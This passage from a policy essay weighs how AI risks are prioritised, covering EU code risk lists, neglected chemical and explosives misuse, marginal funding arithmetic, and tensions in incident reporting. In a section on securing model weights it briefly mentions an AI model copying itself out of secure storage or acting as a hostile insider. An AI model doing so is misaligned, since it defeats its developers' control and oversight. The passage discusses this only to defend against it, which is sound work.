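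Still, the EU's list matters in practice, because a developer must assess the four listed risks even if it doubts that its model poses them. The code names many other examples for developers to consider, including threats to privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. But a developer must treat one of these like the four listed risks only if it identifies it as a systemic risk of its own model. Developers must therefore assess the risk of bioweapons in any case, while someone concerned about discrimination must first persuade them that it is a systemic risk of the model.

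The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest example of narrowing. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and the 2026 edition leaves them out. Bengio and colleagues say that they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that their work should complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit. That division of labour is reasonable if the panel covers the broader issues and governments read the work of both. The narrowing favoured other topics besides misuse, since the new edition also has chapters on jobs, human autonomy, reliability and loss of control.

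Some kinds of misuse are missing from the lists too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's framework for excluding persuasion, as well as loss of control, without strong enough justification. The most prominent threats, biological weapons and cyberattacks, are a much narrower set than misuse as a whole.

### Which misuse gets the attention

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) makes a similar complaint from within the security field. It argues that planning concentrates too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and gives much less scrutiny to states, organised terrorist groups, chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. Making sarin, a nerve agent, involves different technical steps from making a virus, so testing whether a model helps with one is a poor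 guide to whether it helps with the other. The paper adds that someone who tries to use AI for a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

Their criticism applies to some of the best evidence on uplift. Righetti's model covers lone attackers and groups of up to five, and the trial by Hong and colleagues involved tasks that resemble making a virus. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The gap in testing is probably largest for explosives, which aren't on METR's list of threats that developers cover.

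Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, wants AI companies to give conventional terrorism an importance similar to that of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, he compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

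Brobst is right that conventional attacks are much more likely than engineered epidemics, but they also kill far fewer people. AI would have to cause about 70 extra attacks as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing every year to match the 12,000 extra deaths from engineered epidemics in Righetti's median estimates. Righetti's figure could be far too high, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for the two dangers to be equal. The Oklahoma City bombers also learned what they needed from military training, manuals and a novel, so it is unclear how much a chatbot would have helped them.

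Brobst has a stronger case about where the next employee should work. He reports that AI companies have hired many people for CBRN roles but have done little similar hiring for conventional weapons. A company's first bomb expert might notice dangerous answers that nobody has looked for, while another virologist might mostly repeat colleagues' work. This would justify hiring the bomb expert even if epidemics are the greater danger.

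GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* observes that assessments of AI and biology have largely focused on intentional misuse, and calls for more work on preventing biological accidents. AI is likely to increase the amount of biological research and the number of people doing it. Some will be hobbyists or staff at poorly funded laboratories who lack the training or equipment to handle dangerous material safely. GovAI considers laboratory accidents more frequent than misuse but usually less serious, and does not want accident prevention to replace measures against the worst attacks.

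Toner suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation fear losing control of AI at least as much as they fear misuse, but worry that saying so would sound "wacky". They talk instead about stopping hackers and bioterrorists, which sounds respectable, and so use misuse as a "fig leaf". Listeners then judge the proposal by how well it would stop terrorists, and may reject it for reasons unrelated to its real purpose. For instance, a rule that delayed the most advanced models for a year might be a poor defence against terrorists but still give researchers time to check whether those models were safe.

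She recommends adaptation against misuse because humanity has long experience with new technologies that give dangerous people powerful tools. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people. A government that heard only about misuse could follow her advice well and still have no plan for losing control of such machines.

### Spending where it does the most good

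Dividing a budget according to the size of each risk can waste a lot of money, because the value of further spending depends on how much harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of biology causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and laboratory accidents cause 200. Large programmes against misuse have already made the easiest improvements, while hardly anyone has worked on accidents. A funder with another $40 million might therefore prevent more deaths by spending it on accidents.

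| Extra money for one risk | Yearly deaths prevented if it goes to misuse | Yearly deaths prevented if it goes to accidents |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 12 | 40 |
| Second $10 million | 11 | 20 |
| Third $10 million | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth $10 million | 9 | 5 |

Misuse is five times as large a risk as accidents, but the first $10 million should go to accidents, where it prevents 40 deaths rather than the 12 it would prevent if spent on misuse. The second $10 million should also go to accidents. After that, misuse becomes the better choice, and the last $20 million should go there. This split prevents 83 deaths a year, compared with 42 if everything went to misuse and 75 if everything went to accidents.

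Someone could reasonably object that the expected deaths from misuse include a small chance of a catastrophe from which civilisation would not recover. If each death prevented there counted four times as much for that reason, the first $10 million spent against misuse would count as preventing 48 deaths and should come before anything else. The calculation doesn't settle this disagreement, but to use it people have to state how much extra weight they give to catastrophe. Discrimination and lost wages are harder to include because a funder can't easily convert them into deaths. The funder may need to set aside money for them separately, since a comparison based on deaths will always rank them last.

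These estimates will be rough, but a funder may still be able to tell whether a field has three people or three hundred, and whether its most obvious projects lack money. That is often enough to show that the next dollar shouldn't automatically go to the largest risk.

### Measures that work against several risks

The same funder might consider an outbreak detection system that costs $10 million and prevents eight deaths from misuse and seven from accidents. An office responsible only for misuse would reject it, since all four of its other options prevent more than eight. An office responsible only for accidents would prefer any of its first three options. But the system prevents 15 deaths, so it is a better use of $10 million than anything except the first two grants against accidents. Including it raises the total number of deaths prevented from 83 to 87. Separate offices will tend to underfund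 shared measures unless somebody adds up all the benefits.

The system would also detect natural outbreaks, which the example leaves out. Few other defences are useful against so many dangers, but incident reporting comes close. Under the EU code, a developer has to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a violation of fundamental rights. These deadlines apply whether a criminal, a careless employee or the model itself caused the harm, so a report doesn't have to wait until investigators decide whether the incident was misuse.

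The code also encourages companies to include patterns in near misses, which could have become serious incidents but did not. GovAI proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, building on the systems laboratories already use. The same registry could reveal both that a popular chatbot keeps giving unsafe instructions and that somebody has been taking samples without permission.

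Protecting model weights is another shared measure. The code's definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by people, and mentions a model copying itself out of secure storage. Knowing where every copy of the weights is, and strictly controlling who or what can make one, would hinder both a spy and a model that had escaped its developer's control.

However, favoring shared measures, which reduce several risks at once, can also crowd out work on AI's other consequences. Outbreak detection, secure weights and incident reports mostly help against sudden disasters. AI can lower wages across an industry without any incident for a company to report, and securing the weights would not help the workers. If funders supported only shared measures, slower structural effects would get very little funding. Addressing those effects requires separate measures, such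 as better employment statistics and help for people changing careers.

### Labels and review dates

Toner's complaint suggests that anyone who proposes a measure should name the risk it addresses, which is easy to do. If the measure addresses several risks, they should name each one and estimate how much the measure would reduce it. Otherwise, people can defend almost any programme by adding bioterrorism to the list of things it might prevent. Naming risks honestly also helps a government notice when five programmes address the same risk and no programme addresses another.

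The right division of money changes as people spend it. In the example above, the first $20 million should go to work on accidents, but the last $20 million should not. New evidence can also change the division. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI had made beginners several times as successful, that would strengthen the case for funding work against misuse, while another null result with the latest models would weaken it. Each programme should therefore have a date for deciding whether to expand, shrink or end it, and a list of findings that would affect the decision.

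Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported if-then commitments with concrete triggers. They also wanted governance that could change with the technology. A trigger lets a government act before the next scheduled review, and the review covers cases where the trigger never comes, including programmes set up to address a danger that has not appeared.

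Frequent reviews suit some programmes better than others. A company can decide every six months which topics its testers should study, but a country that reconsidered its vaccine factory that often would struggle to hire scientists or sign contracts, and might never finish building it. For slow projects, reviews make more sense at points where stopping would still save a lot of money, such as before construction begins.

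### When one measure works against another

GovAI is right that many measures reduce both accidents and misuse, but even in its registry the two goals conflict. To learn from accidents, investigators promise not to punish people who report their own mistakes, and they want other laboratories to read the details. To stop misuse, they want to know who handled a missing sample, and they may need the police. They also want to keep the details secret, because an account of how a dangerous virus escaped could show an attacker how to release one.

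Suppose a technician notices that a vial is missing. She probably miscounted, but somebody may have stolen it. She might stay silent and hope the vial turns up if every report goes to the police, but if none do, a thief could describe the theft as a miscount. No rule would both bring in every honest report and catch every thief.

One compromise is to send reports to a safety body that keeps names confidential and tells the police only when it sees specific signs of deliberate theft, such as altered records. The body could publish the lessons from an accident without the technical details. The technician would need to know those signs beforehand, or she would have little reason to trust the promise of confidentiality. Some thieves would still escape, and other laboratories would learn less than from a full account. A laboratory that works with ordinary food bacteria should lean towards openness,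 because accidents are its main danger, while one that holds a virus capable of causing a pandemic has much more reason to call the police early.

Another GovAI proposal would require researchers to show that they meet biosafety standards before using AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. This would keep those models from careless laboratories as well as from many attackers. But a poorly funded laboratory that failed the test might turn to an open-weight model with no safeguards and nobody watching for dangerous mistakes. The rule would then reduce misuse of the restricted model while possibly increasing accidents elsewhere. Paying for training and inspections at such laboratories would reduce this problem, and would be a good use of some of the money left after funding work on the larger risk.
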